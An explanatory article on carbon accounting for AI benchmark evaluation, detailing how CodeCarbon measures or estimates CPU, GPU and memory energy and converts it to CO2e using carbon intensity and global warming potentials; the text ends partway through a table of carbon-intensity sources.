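# Carbon accounting for AI benchmark evaluation: how CodeCarbon estimates emissions per task and what the estimates show

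## Evaluation runs and the basic emissions calculation

Carbon accounting for AI benchmark evaluation estimates the greenhouse gases that result from testing an AI model. Testing uses electricity, and most grids still generate some of it from fossil fuels. A few benchmarks now publish these estimates next to each score. The Massive Text Embedding Benchmark (MTEB), which compares models that turn text into lists of numbers for search and classification, does so for each dataset. Its maintainers use CodeCarbon, a free Python library that estimates a computer's electricity use while code runs and converts it into a mass of carbon dioxide.

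The conversion itself is one multiplication. Most of the uncertainty sits in the numbers that go into it.

### Benchmarks, tasks and runs

A benchmark is a fixed set of tests, called tasks, that lets people compare models under the same conditions. *MMTEB* (Enevoldsen, Chung and colleagues, 2025), the paper on the multilingual expansion of MTEB, defines a task as a dataset plus the code that evaluates a model on it. In a clustering task, for example, the dataset holds texts with known topic labels. The code uses the model to turn each text into a list of numbers (an embedding), groups the embeddings with a standard algorithm, and scores how well the groups match the labels.

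An evaluation run is one execution of a model on all or part of a benchmark to obtain scores. Testing a model on all of English MTEB is a run, and so is repeating a single clustering task after fixing a bug.

Graphics processing units (GPUs) are the chips that do most of the work in a run, and researchers measure their use in GPU-hours. One GPU-hour is one GPU in use for one hour. Even a small benchmark can take many GPU-hours, because a language model writes its answers one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each token requires another pass through the model. *Don't Pass@k* (2025), a paper on scoring models from repeated attempts, used only four sets of 30 mathematics questions. But each question and answer averaged about 15,400 tokens, nearly all of them generated by the model, and took 139.6 seconds on average. At that speed, answering all 120 questions once would take about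 4.7 hours. Each of the 20 models answered every question 80 times, because a model that picks its words partly at random may get a question right once and wrong the next time. This took an average of 372 GPU-hours per model and 7,445 in total. The fastest model needed 48.4 GPU-hours for its 9,600 answers, and the slowest needed 894.3.

Other benchmarks take a lot of compute because they are broad. *MedHELM* (2025), a medical suite of 35 benchmarks, estimates that testing takes at most 243 million tokens for Llama 3.3 and 334 million for DeepSeek R1. A jury of other language models then graded answers, which added 42 million and 68 million tokens respectively.

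People often cite an older suite, HELM, for scale. Enevoldsen and colleagues write that evaluating a single 7B model on it (7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model) takes over 4,000 GPU-hours. That figure dates from 2022, and the model size looks wrong. In the cost table of *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), which introduced HELM, only BLOOM passes 4,000 GPU-hours, taking 4,200 with 176 billion parameters. GPT-J, the open model closest to 7B at 6 billion parameters, took 860. *Efficient Benchmarking (of Language Models)*, by Perlitz, Bandel and colleagues (2023), also cites more than 4,000 GPU-hours for a single HELM evaluation but doesn't mention model size, so someone probably added the "7B" by mistake when repeating the figure.

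Still, 860 GPU-hours is about five weeks on one GPU. The same table shows that GPU-hours are an imprecise measure of work. GPT-NeoX, more than three times the size of GPT-J, processed almost the same number of queries in 540 GPU-hours. It spent most of that time on A100s, NVIDIA's data-centre GPU of the period, while GPT-J spent nine-tenths of its time on older gaming cards.

Embedding models need less computation than generative models because they don't generate text. Even so, the first English version of MTEB took up to two days on an A100 for moderately sized language models, partly because the model may have to encode millions of documents for a single retrieval task. Enevoldsen and colleagues shortened the benchmark, largely by shrinking the document collections. They report that the shortened version takes 3.11 hours for GritLM-7B and 0.81 hours for the far smaller all-MiniLM-L12 on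 an H100, the A100's successor.

### Power, energy and carbon intensity

Power is the rate at which a device uses energy, measured in watts (W), or joules per second. At constant power, the energy used is power multiplied by time. A kilowatt-hour (kWh), the unit on household electricity bills, is the energy a 1,000 W device uses in an hour, or 3.6 million joules. A GPU that draws 500 W for two hours uses 1 kWh, as does one that draws 250 W for four hours. Estimating the energy used by a run therefore requires both its power draw and its duration.

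Carbon intensity is the number of grams of CO2-equivalent (CO2e) emitted per kilowatt-hour of electricity, and it depends on the mix of power stations supplying that electricity. CO2e is the mass of carbon dioxide that would warm the climate as much as a given mix of greenhouse gases over a stated period, usually 100 years.

The basic formula, which also opens CodeCarbon's *Methodology*, the library's technical documentation, is:

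emissions (g CO2e) = energy (kWh) × carbon intensity (g CO2e/kWh)

Where nobody has measured the energy, power × time takes its place, and the calculation has three inputs.

### One run, worked through

Take GritLM-7B's run on the shortened English MTEB. Suppose that the H100 drew 0.7 kW from start to finish, and that its electricity had a carbon intensity of 475 g/kWh:

3.11 h × 0.7 kW = 2.18 kWh

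2.18 kWh × 475 g/kWh ≈ 1.03 kg CO2e

Only the running time in this calculation is an observation. Enevoldsen and colleagues timed the run; the other two inputs are assumptions.

The 0.7 kW is a catalogue figure, the chip's thermal design power (TDP). *Calculating Software's Energy Use and Carbon Emissions* (Pathania, Bamby and colleagues, 2025) defines TDP as the maximum heat a component gives off under a steady workload, which helps engineers choose the cooling. TDP can also serve as an estimate of the power draw at full load. Computing documentation from the University of Tübingen lists a TDP of up to 700 W for the SXM version of the H100 and 300 to 350 W for the PCIe version. The 3.11 hours are for "an H100", which could be either version.

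The 475 g/kWh figure is a world average from the International Energy Agency. CodeCarbon uses it when no more local figure is available. It is not specific to the grid that powered the machine running GritLM-7B.

*Towards the Systematic Reporting of the Energy and Carbon Footprints* (Henderson, Hu and colleagues, 2020) points out that multiplying TDP by time assumes the GPU is 100% busy, and that other researchers have applied a factor of 33% instead. *Quantifying the Carbon Emissions of Machine Learning* (Lacoste, Schmidt and colleagues, 2019) lists grid carbon intensities of 20 g/kWh for Quebec and 736.6 g/kWh for Iowa. The table puts these values into the example one at a time to show how much each choice matters.

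| Version of the example | Energy | Emissions |
|---|---|---|
| As above: 700 W, 475 g/kWh | 2.18 kWh | 1.03 kg |
| PCIe card at 350 W | 1.09 kWh | 0.52 kg |
| 700 W with a 33% utilisation factor | 0.72 kWh | 0.34 kg |
| 700 W on Quebec's grid | 2.18 kWh | 0.04 kg |
| 700 W on Iowa's grid | 2.18 kWh | 1.60 kg |

Every row uses the same 3.11-hour run, but the highest result is about 37 times the lowest. None of the rows includes the processor, memory or cooling. "About a kilogram" is therefore fair only as a rough size, somewhere between a gram and a tonne, and the results are not precise enough to justify a second decimal place.

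### Static estimates, dynamic estimates and external metering

The example is a static estimate, which multiplies running time by a fixed wattage. In *Ground-Truthing AI Energy Consumption*, Fischer (2025) compares this method to dynamic estimation and to measurement with an external meter.

A static estimate needs no special software or access to the machine, so anyone can make one years later from the hardware and hours reported in a paper. However, it assigns the same wattage to every model on a given GPU. By the method above, all-MiniLM-L12 comes out at 0.27 kg, a little over a quarter of GritLM-7B's figure, only because it ran for 0.81 hours rather than 3.11. Fischer found that power draw tends to rise with model size. If that holds here, the smaller model also drew less power, and the static estimates understate the difference in emissions.

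A dynamic estimate follows the hardware during the run. Software asks the chips for their current power at short intervals, multiplies each reading by the length of the interval, and adds up the results:

energy = Σ (power in interval t × length of interval t)

CodeCarbon measures power every 15 seconds by default. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the GPU in the example drew 0.65 kW for two hours while encoding documents, then 0.15 kW for the remaining 1.11 hours while the main processor loaded files and computed scores. The dynamic estimate would be 1.47 kWh, about a third less than the static estimate of 2.18 kWh. Processors and GPUs often report their power, but few machines report it for the power supply, fans or attached devices, so a dynamic estimate tends to miss part of what the machine uses. Many rented cloud machines also block access to the processor's energy counters.

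With external metering, a physical meter between the wall socket and the computer records all the electricity that passes through it. Fischer used a basic plug-in meter, which sells for under ten euros, and pointed a camera at its display to capture the reading before and after each experiment. External metering is the standard for checking the other methods, but Pathania and colleagues note that it becomes unfeasible as the number of servers grows. A customer renting a GPU in someone else's data centre can't plug in a meter at all. The reading also includes the energy used by anything else the computer was running. Because the meter measures only energy, converting the reading to emissions still requires a carbon intensity, which somebody has to look up or assume.

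Researchers differ on whether reading a chip's energy counters counts as measurement or estimation. Pathania and colleagues class it as monitoring, together with physical meters, while Fischer calls it estimation because the counters cover only some of the components. Fischer's usage suits benchmark emissions better because they depend on the energy consumed by the whole run.

### From the ML Emissions Calculator to CodeCarbon

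The first well-known tool was a web page called the Machine Learning Emissions Calculator, released in 2019 by researchers from the Montréal AI institute Mila, the company Element AI and Polytechnique Montréal. Mila's *Montreal researchers launch an AI carbon footprint calculator* presented it as a way for the AI community to understand the impact of training its models. The user enters the type of GPU, the hours and the server's region, and the page returns an approximate mass of CO2e. This is a static estimate, much like the worked example. Lacoste and colleagues built the tool mainly to raise awareness, and they acknowledged that cloud companies disclosed little about their real emissions and that the tool covered training but not the later use of a model. Its code repository, *Machine Learning's CO2 Impact* (Lacoste, Luccioni and Schmidt), now describes it as "passively maintained", with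 no active updates to data or code, so its grid figures are going out of date.

Lottick, Susai and colleagues at Haverford College presented a Python package in *Energy Usage Reports* (2019). It converted a program's energy use into CO2 according to the local electricity mix, and added comparisons such as miles driven by car. The group wanted these reports to become a standard part of accountability for algorithms.

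In 2020, Henderson and colleagues released experiment-impact-tracker. They had sampled 100 papers from NeurIPS 2019, a leading machine-learning conference. Of these, 45 reported running time and 46 named the hardware, but only one measured energy and none reported carbon emissions. They suspected this was partly because the data was tedious to collect. Users could add their tool to a program with three lines of code. It repeatedly read the chips' power use in the background and used the machine's internet address to look up the regional carbon intensity. On a shared machine, it assigned each program its share of the energy.

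They also had a technical reason to prefer hardware readings. Many researchers judged efficiency by counting arithmetic operations, but when Henderson and colleagues compared image classifiers of different designs, those counts accounted for only about 8% of the variation in energy use. They also applied the tracker to their own experiments, which used 24.344 kWh and produced 8.021 kg of CO2e, or about 329 g/kWh.

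Fischer writes that experiment-impact-tracker saw little further development and that CodeCarbon soon surpassed it. According to Mila's *Top AI Experts Create CodeCarbon* (2020), Mila and Haverford College released CodeCarbon on 1 December 2020 with BCG GAMMA, the data-science arm of the Boston Consulting Group, and Comet.ml, whose software logs machine-learning experiments. Comet's launch post, *Introducing CodeCarbon, an Open Source Tool to Track the CO2 Emissions*, says they created it because promising tools existed but none had become the industry standard. CodeCarbon kept a log for each experiment and added up the totals for a project or a whole organisation.

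CodeCarbon is now a French non-profit that relies mostly on volunteers, and it lists the four founding organisations as historical research partners. Sasha Luccioni, who co-wrote the 2019 calculator, is among the maintainers. The group also offers EcoLogits, a tool for models that people can use only through a company's online interface. Benchmark authors often test such models and cannot measure the power use of the chips that run them. The HELM paper could give GPU-hours for the open models but only a cost in dollars for the commercial ones.

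Enevoldsen and colleagues write that they added CodeCarbon to MTEB because running its tasks has an environmental impact. The software estimates each task's emissions in kilograms of CO2e, and the project publishes these estimates in a public results repository with the scores and running times.

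## How CodeCarbon obtains its energy figure

The emissions that MTEB publishes for a task are based on an energy figure for one computer. CodeCarbon calculates this figure by adding the energy used by the CPU, GPU and memory (RAM). Some machines have sensors that measure a component's energy use. When CodeCarbon can't read a sensor for a component, it usually estimates the energy use from assumptions (a modelled fallback) and records the estimate in the same column it would use for a measurement.

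CodeCarbon (2026) released the current version, 3.3.3, on 22 November 2026. Some of its rules differ from those behind older published figures, so readers need the version number in a log to know which rules apply.

### From start to stop

To track a piece of code, a user puts one command before it and another after it. The first command makes CodeCarbon identify the processor, the GPUs and the amount of memory, and choose a source of data on the processor's power use. According to CodeCarbon's *Frequently Asked Questions*, this detection happens once per Python process, and later trackers in the same process start much faster.

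A timer then triggers a measurement every 15 seconds by default. Each time, CodeCarbon calculates how much energy each component has used since the previous measurement. It multiplies that by a setting for data-centre overhead, 1.0 by default, and adds the result to the component's running total. The stop command ends the timer and triggers one last measurement for the remaining seconds. CodeCarbon then adds up the three totals, multiplies the sum by the carbon intensity of the electricity, and writes a row to the file emissions.csv.

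Users can also have CodeCarbon write rows to its log during a run. Each row holds the total so far, so adding the rows together counts the early part of the run repeatedly. CodeCarbon's *Output*, the reference for the log's columns, advises taking only the last row of each run.

### Energy counters and sampled power

CodeCarbon uses energy counters where it can. A counter keeps a running total, so the difference between two readings is the energy used between them. A power reading shows only the rate of energy use at the moment it is taken.

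NVIDIA's GPUs have such a counter. NVIDIA's *cuda.bindings.nvml.device_get_total_energy_consumption* defines it as the GPU's total energy consumption, in millijoules, since the driver was last reloaded. If the counter reads 5,000,000 at one measurement and 9,800,000 at the next, the GPU used 4,800 joules in between, regardless of what it was running.

Sampling misses changes in power between readings, so it can produce errors that an energy counter avoids. Suppose a GPU spends 0.3 seconds of every second at 600 W and the other 0.7 seconds at 200 W. Its average power is 320 W, which over 15 seconds gives the same 4,800 joules. Software that reads the power once a second, always at the same point in the cycle, will get either 600 W every time or 200 W every time, and will calculate 9,000 or 3,000 joules. Real samples seldom produce errors this large.

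When an energy counter is available, CodeCarbon calculates power by dividing the counter's increase by the time since the last measurement. Occasionally, two measurements happen almost at the same time, so CodeCarbon divides a fraction of a joule by a tiny fraction of a second and can log an absurd power figure, such as 2.5 million watts. The energy total is still correct because it comes directly from the counter.

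The difference between counters and samples matters most for short tasks. A four-second task ends before the 15-second timer first fires. A counter can still measure it, because CodeCarbon reads the counter when the task starts and stops. CodeCarbon's *Improve Measurement Accuracy with RAPL* recommends checking counter access with a test that tracks a pause of only five seconds. Without a counter, CodeCarbon uses a second timer that samples power once a second, so it estimates a four-second task's energy from about four samples. The release notes in Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of codecarbon* list a fix in version 3.0.3, from July 2025, for tasks that intermittently showed zero energy.

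Like an odometer with too few digits, a counter eventually rolls over to zero. Raffin and Trystram (2024), in *Dissecting the software-based measurement of CPU energy consumption*, cite Intel's manual for a rollover after about 60 seconds under heavy load. The processor gives no signal when this happens. Software has to notice that the new reading is lower than the old one and add the counter's range:

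energy used = new reading − old reading + range

CodeCarbon's maintainers tested an AMD desktop whose energy counter would roll over after 234 seconds at 280 W, a range of about 65,500 joules. On that machine, a reading of 65,000 joules followed by one of 1,200 means that the processor used 1,700 joules between readings. The correction works only if measurements come more often than rollovers. The default interval is much shorter than 234 seconds, but a user who lengthened it to five minutes could undercount by about 65,500 joules per measurement at 280 W. Raffin and Trystram found rollover bugs in many measurement tools, some still unfixed in 2024.

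### Reading the processor through RAPL

The processor's counters are part of RAPL (Running Average Power Limit), a power-management feature that Intel introduced in 2011. RAPL lets software limit a chip's power and read its energy use. According to Raffin and Trystram, AMD's version, from 2017, is so similar that programs use it in the same way. Linux presents each counter as a file containing an energy value in microjoules, and CodeCarbon reads those files.

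RAPL has one counter for each of several overlapping parts of the machine, called domains. The "core" domain covers the computing cores. The "package" domain covers everything in the processor's housing, including the cores. Many Intel machines also have a "psys" domain, which covers the package and other parts of the computer. CodeCarbon's *RAPL Metrics* gives readings of 15.37 W for core, 21.35 W for package and 24.69 W for psys from a 2025 laptop under load. Adding these three readings would count the cores three times.

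CodeCarbon uses the package domain by default. The maintainers chose it because it updates reliably under load and matches the processor's TDP on different generations of chip, but it misses some of the machine's power use. On one idle laptop, the package reading was 3.85 W and the psys reading was 6.66 W, while the battery was discharging at about 6 W. Psys was closer to the battery figure, and Raffin and Trystram found that it matched an external meter on the recent laptops they tested. But on a 2017 laptop, the maintainers got a psys reading of 12.21 W while the battery was supplying only 9.31 W. Users can switch to psys if they trust it on their machine.

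Many users can't read any of these files because Linux now lets only the administrator read the counters by default. The restriction followed an attack called PLATYPUS, which used RAPL's energy readings to infer something about what a processor was computing. In the published results, extracting an encryption key took between 26 and 277 hours. Defeating a Linux defence that hides the location of the operating system's core in memory took about 20 seconds of readings.

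CodeCarbon's maintainers say that restoring access to the RAPL counters takes about two minutes on a personal machine. Someone running a benchmark on a shared cluster would have to ask the administrator. Most containers and virtual machines have no RAPL counters, so CodeCarbon usually estimates energy use on rented machines. It prints a warning when Linux denies access, but the warning is easy to miss in a notebook or among a training program's messages.

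### Counting one AMD chip twice

On some AMD processors, CodeCarbon's power figure was wrong even though the counters worked. CodeCarbon's maintainers tested a 2017 gaming computer with a Threadripper 1950X, which has more than one die (piece of silicon) in a single housing. Linux listed two package counters, one per die, and each showed 68 W. CodeCarbon reported 137 W for the processor, more than the 125 W that a plug meter showed for the entire computer.

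The two files showed the same counter, which covered the whole chip. An earlier edition of CodeCarbon's *RAPL Metrics* printed the 137 W without comment and advised users of multi-die AMD chips to add all the dies together. The current edition marks the figure as an error. CodeCarbon now looks for counters that hold the same value at the start of a run, and drops one only if both then record exactly the same energy over a measurement interval. The second check keeps CodeCarbon from dropping a valid counter on a computer with two processors, whose counters might match once by chance.

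A related fault affected Linux itself. Ugwekar, in *[PATCH 0/2] Fix energy-pkg event for AMD CPUs*, measured one processor's package energy over a second and got 36.60 joules through a single core but 414.03 joules across the whole system, because Linux counted the package's energy once for each die. The test used the Linux tool perf, not the files that CodeCarbon reads. However, the second version of the fix, which Ugwekar, in *[PATCH v2 0/2] RAPL driver fixes for AMD CPUs*, posted in July 2024, also changed the driver behind those files.

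Some Intel chips can also cause double counting because they list the same domain under both an older and a newer interface. CodeCarbon counts only the newer one. Version 3.1.0, released in November 2025, included a fix to how CodeCarbon handles the newer interface (CodeCarbon, 2025).

An older log that names a Threadripper or an EPYC (AMD's server line) may therefore overstate the processor's energy by a factor of two or more. An average power above the chip's TDP is a warning sign, but an overstated figure can also fall below the TDP, as the false 137 W does for the Threadripper, whose TDP is 180 W.

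### Which source CodeCarbon tries first

CodeCarbon chooses a source for the processor once, at the start, and takes the first that works.

| Machine | Order of sources |
|---|---|
| Linux | RAPL, then an estimate from load |
| Raspberry Pi 5 | RAPL, then the board's power-management chip, then an estimate |
| Windows | Energy Meter Interface, then Intel Power Gadget, then an estimate |
| Mac with an Intel chip | Intel Power Gadget, then powermetrics, then an estimate |
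| Mac with an Apple chip | An estimate from load |

Windows 11 provides access to the RAPL counters through the Energy Meter Interface, which doesn't work inside virtual machines. Intel has discontinued Power Gadget. Apple's powermetrics tool can read Apple chips, but on those chips CodeCarbon tries it only if it can't find psutil, a Python library that reports how busy a computer is. CodeCarbon installs psutil along with itself, so this never happens in a normal installation.

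Two settings override the table. One makes CodeCarbon estimate power from load even where a counter is available. The other, force_cpu_power, lets the user enter a wattage, which CodeCarbon uses as the maximum for a load-based estimate rather than a constant value. If the user enters 65, CodeCarbon can log as little as 6.5 W. The setting also turns off RAPL, so on a machine with working counters it replaces a reading with an estimate.

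CodeCarbon shows which source it used only in the messages it prints at the start of a run, not in the emissions.csv file. People seldom publish those messages.

### Estimating the processor's power

When no energy counter is available, CodeCarbon starts from the processor's thermal design power (TDP). It looks up the processor model in a built-in list of more than 2,000 Intel and AMD processors. If the model isn't on the list, it assumes 4 W for each thread, meaning each stream of instructions the chip can run at the same time. If it can't identify the model, it assumes 85 W. On a computer with two processors, it doubles the listed or per-thread figure, but not the 85 W.

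It then adjusts for how busy the chip is, and the formula depends on the tracking mode. Machine mode, the default, covers everything running on the computer. Process mode tries to isolate the user's own program, which makes sense on a shared machine. With load as a fraction between 0 and 1, the formulas are:

machine mode: power = TDP × (0.1 + 0.9 × load³)

process mode: power = TDP × load

In machine mode, load is the share of time that the whole processor is busy. In process mode, it is the processor time used by the program and any programs it starts, divided by the time available on all cores.

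For a 125 W chip at 50% load, CodeCarbon's machine mode applies a factor of 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5³ = 0.2125, so it estimates 26.6 W. In process mode, it assigns 62.5 W to a program that fully occupies half of the chip's cores.

| Load | Machine mode | Process mode |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 12.5 W | 0 W |
| 25% | 14.3 W | 31.3 W |
| 50% | 26.6 W | 62.5 W |
| 75% | 60.0 W | 93.8 W |
| 100% | 125 W | 125 W |

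Between about 10% load and full load, this fallback gives a higher figure in process mode than in machine mode, even when the program is the only thing running. A program's share should not exceed the machine's total. Two evaluation runs that used different modes are therefore not comparable if either relied on this fallback. RAPL avoids the problem because the mode then changes only how much of the reading is assigned to the program.

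The cubic formula is also sensitive to how quickly the load changes. A 125 W chip that alternates between one second at full load and one second idle has an average load of 50%. CodeCarbon's one-second samples would alternate between 125 W and 12.5 W, averaging about 69 W. If the bursts were much shorter than a second, every sample would show 50% load, and the estimate would fall to 26.6 W.

GPU benchmarks often leave most of the CPU idle. With one busy thread out of 64, the load is under 2%, and machine mode gives almost exactly its minimum of 10% of TDP. The estimate for such runs therefore depends far more on that minimum than on the cubic relationship between load and power.

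CodeCarbon's maintainers say the code contains no source for the cubic exponent, the 10% floor or the lack of a floor in process mode, and they call these "plausible defaults, not measurements". They also give no source for the 4 W per thread or the 85 W. On the processors they tested, the load-based estimate ranged from about 60% below RAPL to 190% above it.

CodeCarbon uses another fallback when psutil isn't installed. It can't measure how busy the processor is, so it assumes a constant power draw of half the TDP. This is now rare, but it explains a number that appears in older logs.

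### Reading the GPU

CodeCarbon reads an NVIDIA GPU's energy counter through NVML, NVIDIA's management library. It has taken energy directly from NVML since version 2.3.0, released in August 2023. AMD has a similar library for its GPUs.

The reading always covers the whole GPU, even in process mode. If two people share a GPU and both run CodeCarbon, each logs all the energy the GPU uses.

Some GPUs have no energy counter that CodeCarbon can read, including NVIDIA cards older than the Volta generation and many GPUs that a data centre has divided between virtual machines. In these cases, CodeCarbon samples the GPU's power once a second and multiplies the average by the length of the interval. It does the same if a counter fails temporarily, then corrects for any error once the counter recovers. For example, if CodeCarbon estimated 9,000 joules during the failure and the counter shows that the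 GPU used 8,400, it subtracts the extra 600 from the following intervals.

If the library is missing or can't find the GPU, CodeCarbon makes no estimate and counts the GPU's energy as zero. For a processor it can't identify, by contrast, it assumes 85 W. When a model runs on a GPU, the GPU uses the most energy, so leaving it out is a much bigger error than a poor guess about the processor. The omission is easy to spot because the log shows no GPU energy for a run that obviously used a GPU.

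On Macs with Apple chips, the GPU is part of the main chip, and the only tool that reads its power use is powermetrics, which CodeCarbon doesn't normally have access to. When a model runs on a MacBook's GPU, CodeCarbon therefore estimates the processor's energy but records none for the GPU.

### Guessing the memory

Almost no computer lets ordinary software read the power its memory uses, though the Raspberry Pi 5 does. Some servers have a RAPL domain named "dram", but it is unclear what it measures. Raffin and Trystram link it to the memory attached to each processor, while CodeCarbon's maintainers think it covers only the memory controller and leave it out by default.

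CodeCarbon guesses how much power the memory uses. It first infers the number of memory modules (the removable sticks that hold the chips) from the total amount of memory, assuming, for instance, two modules for 8 GB, four for 32 GB, and eight for anything from 65 to 128 GB. On an ordinary Intel or AMD machine, it then assigns 5 W to each of the first four modules, 90% of that to each of the next four, 80% to each of the next eight, and 70% to each one after that. The minimum total is 10 W.

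Version 2 used a simpler rule of 3 W for every 8 GB of RAM. Version 3.0.0 replaced it in April 2025 because RAM power depends more on the number of modules than on their capacity.

| Memory | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 GB | 3 W | 10 W |
| 32 GB | 12 W | 20 W |
| 64 GB | 24 W | 20 W |
| 128 GB | 48 W | 38 W |
| 1 TB | 384 W | 38 W |

For a large server, the logged memory energy would have dropped by 90% after a CodeCarbon update, with no change to the hardware or the work.

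The new rule makes more physical sense, but its numbers are less well sourced. The old ratio came from a web page by Crucial, a memory brand, whereas CodeCarbon's maintainers write that neither the 5 W figure nor the reductions for larger machines has a source cited in the code. CodeCarbon can also guess the number of modules wrong. It assumes that a 1 TB server has eight 128 GB modules and assigns it 38 W, but if the server has sixteen 64 GB modules, the same rule should give 70 W. A user who knows the real configuration can enter a wattage instead.

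In machine mode, CodeCarbon uses a fixed estimate for memory, regardless of how heavily the memory is used, although it tries to track the rest of the hardware.

### The PUE setting

PUE (power usage effectiveness) is a data centre's total electricity use divided by the electricity its computing equipment uses. CodeCarbon cannot determine this figure, so it uses a default of 1.0, which means no overhead, unless the user enters the data centre's actual PUE.

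If the user sets a power usage effectiveness (PUE) value, CodeCarbon multiplies each component's energy by it at every measurement, so the processor, GPU and memory columns already include the data centre's overhead. If a GPU uses 1 kWh in a data centre with a PUE of 1.5, the log shows 1.5 kWh of GPU energy. A reader who mistakes this for the GPU's own consumption and applies the PUE again gets 2.25 kWh, which is 50% too much. Dividing the logged figure by the value in the PUE column gives the GPU's own consumption.

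Until version 3.3.1, from September 2026, CodeCarbon applied the PUE only to energy. It now also applies the PUE to the power columns, so with a PUE of 1.5, a component that draws 100 W appears as 150 W. In an older log with the same PUE, power multiplied by time equals only two-thirds of the recorded energy.

### A log row from 2023

A published row of CodeCarbon 2.3.1 output from September 2023, from a project called Aira, shows how much of a total can come from assumptions. It records a training run that lasted 6,527 seconds (1 hour 49 minutes) on a machine in Singapore with one A100 GPU. An evaluation run fills in the same columns.

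| Component | Average power | Energy | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor | 42.5 W | 0.077 kWh | Half the 85 W default |
| GPU | 333.7 W | 0.601 kWh | NVML |
| Memory | 31.3 W | 0.057 kWh | 83.5 GB at 3 W per 8 GB |
| Total | | 0.735 kWh | |

The log doesn't record where the power figures come from, but their sources can be inferred from the arithmetic. The processor figure of 42.5 W is exactly half of 85 W, and a real processor would be unlikely to average such a round number. The log describes the processor only as an Intel Xeon at 2.20 GHz, with no model number to look up, which would explain why CodeCarbon used a default. The memory figure of 31.3 W is 83.48 GB multiplied by 3 W per 8 GB. Memory modules come in sizes such as 16, 32 and 64 GB, and no ordinary set of them adds up to 83.5 GB. The run probably used part of a larger server, in which case the number of modules it used can't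 be determined.

Only the GPU's 0.601 kWh came from a sensor, and the rest was estimated from assumptions. The GPU accounted for 82% of the total, which limited the error from those assumptions in this case. If CodeCarbon had not detected the GPU, it would have reported 0.134 kWh.

The assumptions matter more when the GPU uses less power. In March 2024 the same version of CodeCarbon logged a run in the Netherlands on a T4, a small NVIDIA card that averaged 69 W. The processor was a 64-core AMD EPYC, very different from the chip in Singapore, but CodeCarbon again recorded its power as 42.5 W. The GPU accounted for 0.228 of the 0.533 kWh total, and the rest, more than half, came from the default wattage and the memory rule.

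Under the current rules, a machine with 83.5 GB of memory counts as having eight modules, the first four at 5 W and the other four at 4.5 W, or 38 W in all. This would raise the memory energy in the Aira row from 0.057 to 0.069 kWh for the same running time, adding less than 2% to the total.

The processor's estimate could change more. The log lists 12 threads, so if CodeCarbon's current list still has no match for the chip, it would assume a TDP of 48 W and estimate the processor's power at between 4.8 and 48 W, depending on load. The total for the whole run would then be between 0.68 and 0.76 kWh. Version 2.3.1 didn't log the processor's load, so this range can't be narrowed.

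## CO2-equivalent and the carbon intensity of electricity

According to CodeCarbon's FAQ, the carbon intensity of the electricity is often a larger source of error than the energy estimate. Newer assumptions about the processor and memory would change the energy total for the 2023 run in Singapore by less than a tenth, but running the same code in West Virginia instead of Vermont would multiply its emissions by 37.

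### What CO2e adds up

Generating electricity releases several greenhouse gases, mainly carbon dioxide (CO2), methane and nitrous oxide. To express them as a single figure, accountants multiply the mass of each gas by its global warming potential (GWP) and add the results. A gas's GWP is the heat that one kilogram of it traps over a chosen period, divided by the heat that one kilogram of CO2 traps over the same period.

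CO2e = Σ (mass of gas × GWP of gas)

The GWP of CO2 is therefore always 1. The current values for the other gases come from the Sixth Assessment Report (2021) of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research.

| Gas | GWP over 100 years | GWP over 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide | 1 | 1 |
| Methane from fossil fuels | 29.8 | 82.5 |
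| Methane from other sources | 27.0 | 79.7 |
| Nitrous oxide | 273 | 273 |

Methane traps far more heat than CO2 but breaks down after about 12 years on average. Its average warming effect relative to CO2 is smaller over 100 years than over 20 because it is gone for most of the longer period. Nitrous oxide lasts about a century, and its relative effect is nearly the same over both periods. Fossil methane has a slightly higher relative effect than other methane because it breaks down into CO2 whose carbon had been underground.

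Suppose, with invented amounts, that producing 1 kWh in a gas-fired power station releases 400 g of CO2 and 0.01 g of nitrous oxide from the chimney, and that 3 g of methane leaks from the wells and pipelines that supply it. Over 100 years:

400 × 1 + 3 × 29.8 + 0.01 × 273 ≈ 492 g CO2e

Over 20 years:

400 × 1 + 3 × 82.5 + 0.01 × 273 ≈ 650 g CO2e

The second figure is 32% higher for the same gases, but neither figure is more correct. A 20-year horizon gives more weight to warming in the next two decades, while a 100-year horizon gives more to later warming. Greenhouse gas inventories nearly always use 100 years. The GWPs are also uncertain. The IPCC gives an uncertainty of ±11 for the 100-year value for fossil methane, which changes the result in this example by 33 g either way.

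CodeCarbon users can't change the time horizon behind its CO2-equivalent figures, because the library stores only the final carbon intensities. Converting one to a 20-year basis requires knowing how much of it comes from methane.

### From power stations to a carbon intensity

A grid's carbon intensity is the total emissions of its power stations divided by the electricity they generate. When only the mix of fuels is known, the same figure comes from a weighted average:

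carbon intensity = Σ (share of electricity from a source × carbon intensity of that source)

CodeCarbon works through a grid with 25% coal, 35% petroleum, 26% natural gas and 14% nuclear. Its table assigns these sources 995, 816, 743 and 29 g/kWh:

0.25 × 995 + 0.35 × 816 + 0.26 × 743 + 0.14 × 29 ≈ 732 g/kWh

The per-source figures are averages over many power stations, and published estimates differ. CodeCarbon's 743 g for gas is about 50% higher than the 490 g that the IPCC's 2014 assessment gives as the median for an efficient modern gas plant. Using 490 g lowers the carbon intensity in the example to 666 g/kWh. The difference matters less than it used to, because CodeCarbon now gets most of its carbon intensity values ready-made. It still calculates them from the per-source table for Canadian provinces, whose data comes as a fuel mix.

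Carbon intensity factors also differ in which stages of electricity generation they cover. A power-plant-only factor counts the gases that leave the plant while it runs. A lifecycle factor also counts emissions from extracting and transporting the fuel and from building the plant. In the gas example, a plant-only factor excludes the leaked methane, which lowers the result from 492 to 403 g/kWh. Neither figure includes emissions from construction.

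Plant-only and lifecycle factors differ most, proportionally, for clean sources. Wind, solar, hydroelectric and nuclear plants burn no fuel, so a plant-only factor can put them at zero. CodeCarbon's table has lifecycle-style figures of 26 g for wind and hydroelectricity, 29 g for nuclear and 48 g for solar. The dataset CodeCarbon uses for countries lists the Central African Republic, whose electricity is all hydroelectric, at zero, which would give any benchmark run there zero emissions. Because a lifecycle figure can't be zero, the maintainers treat this value as missing data and calculate the intensity from the fuel mix.

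A lifecycle factor includes the emissions from building the power station but not those from making the computer, which CodeCarbon doesn't count.

### How CodeCarbon chooses a value

CodeCarbon goes through six possible sources in order and uses the first that gives it a value.

| Order | Source | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A number entered by the user | The user has set one |
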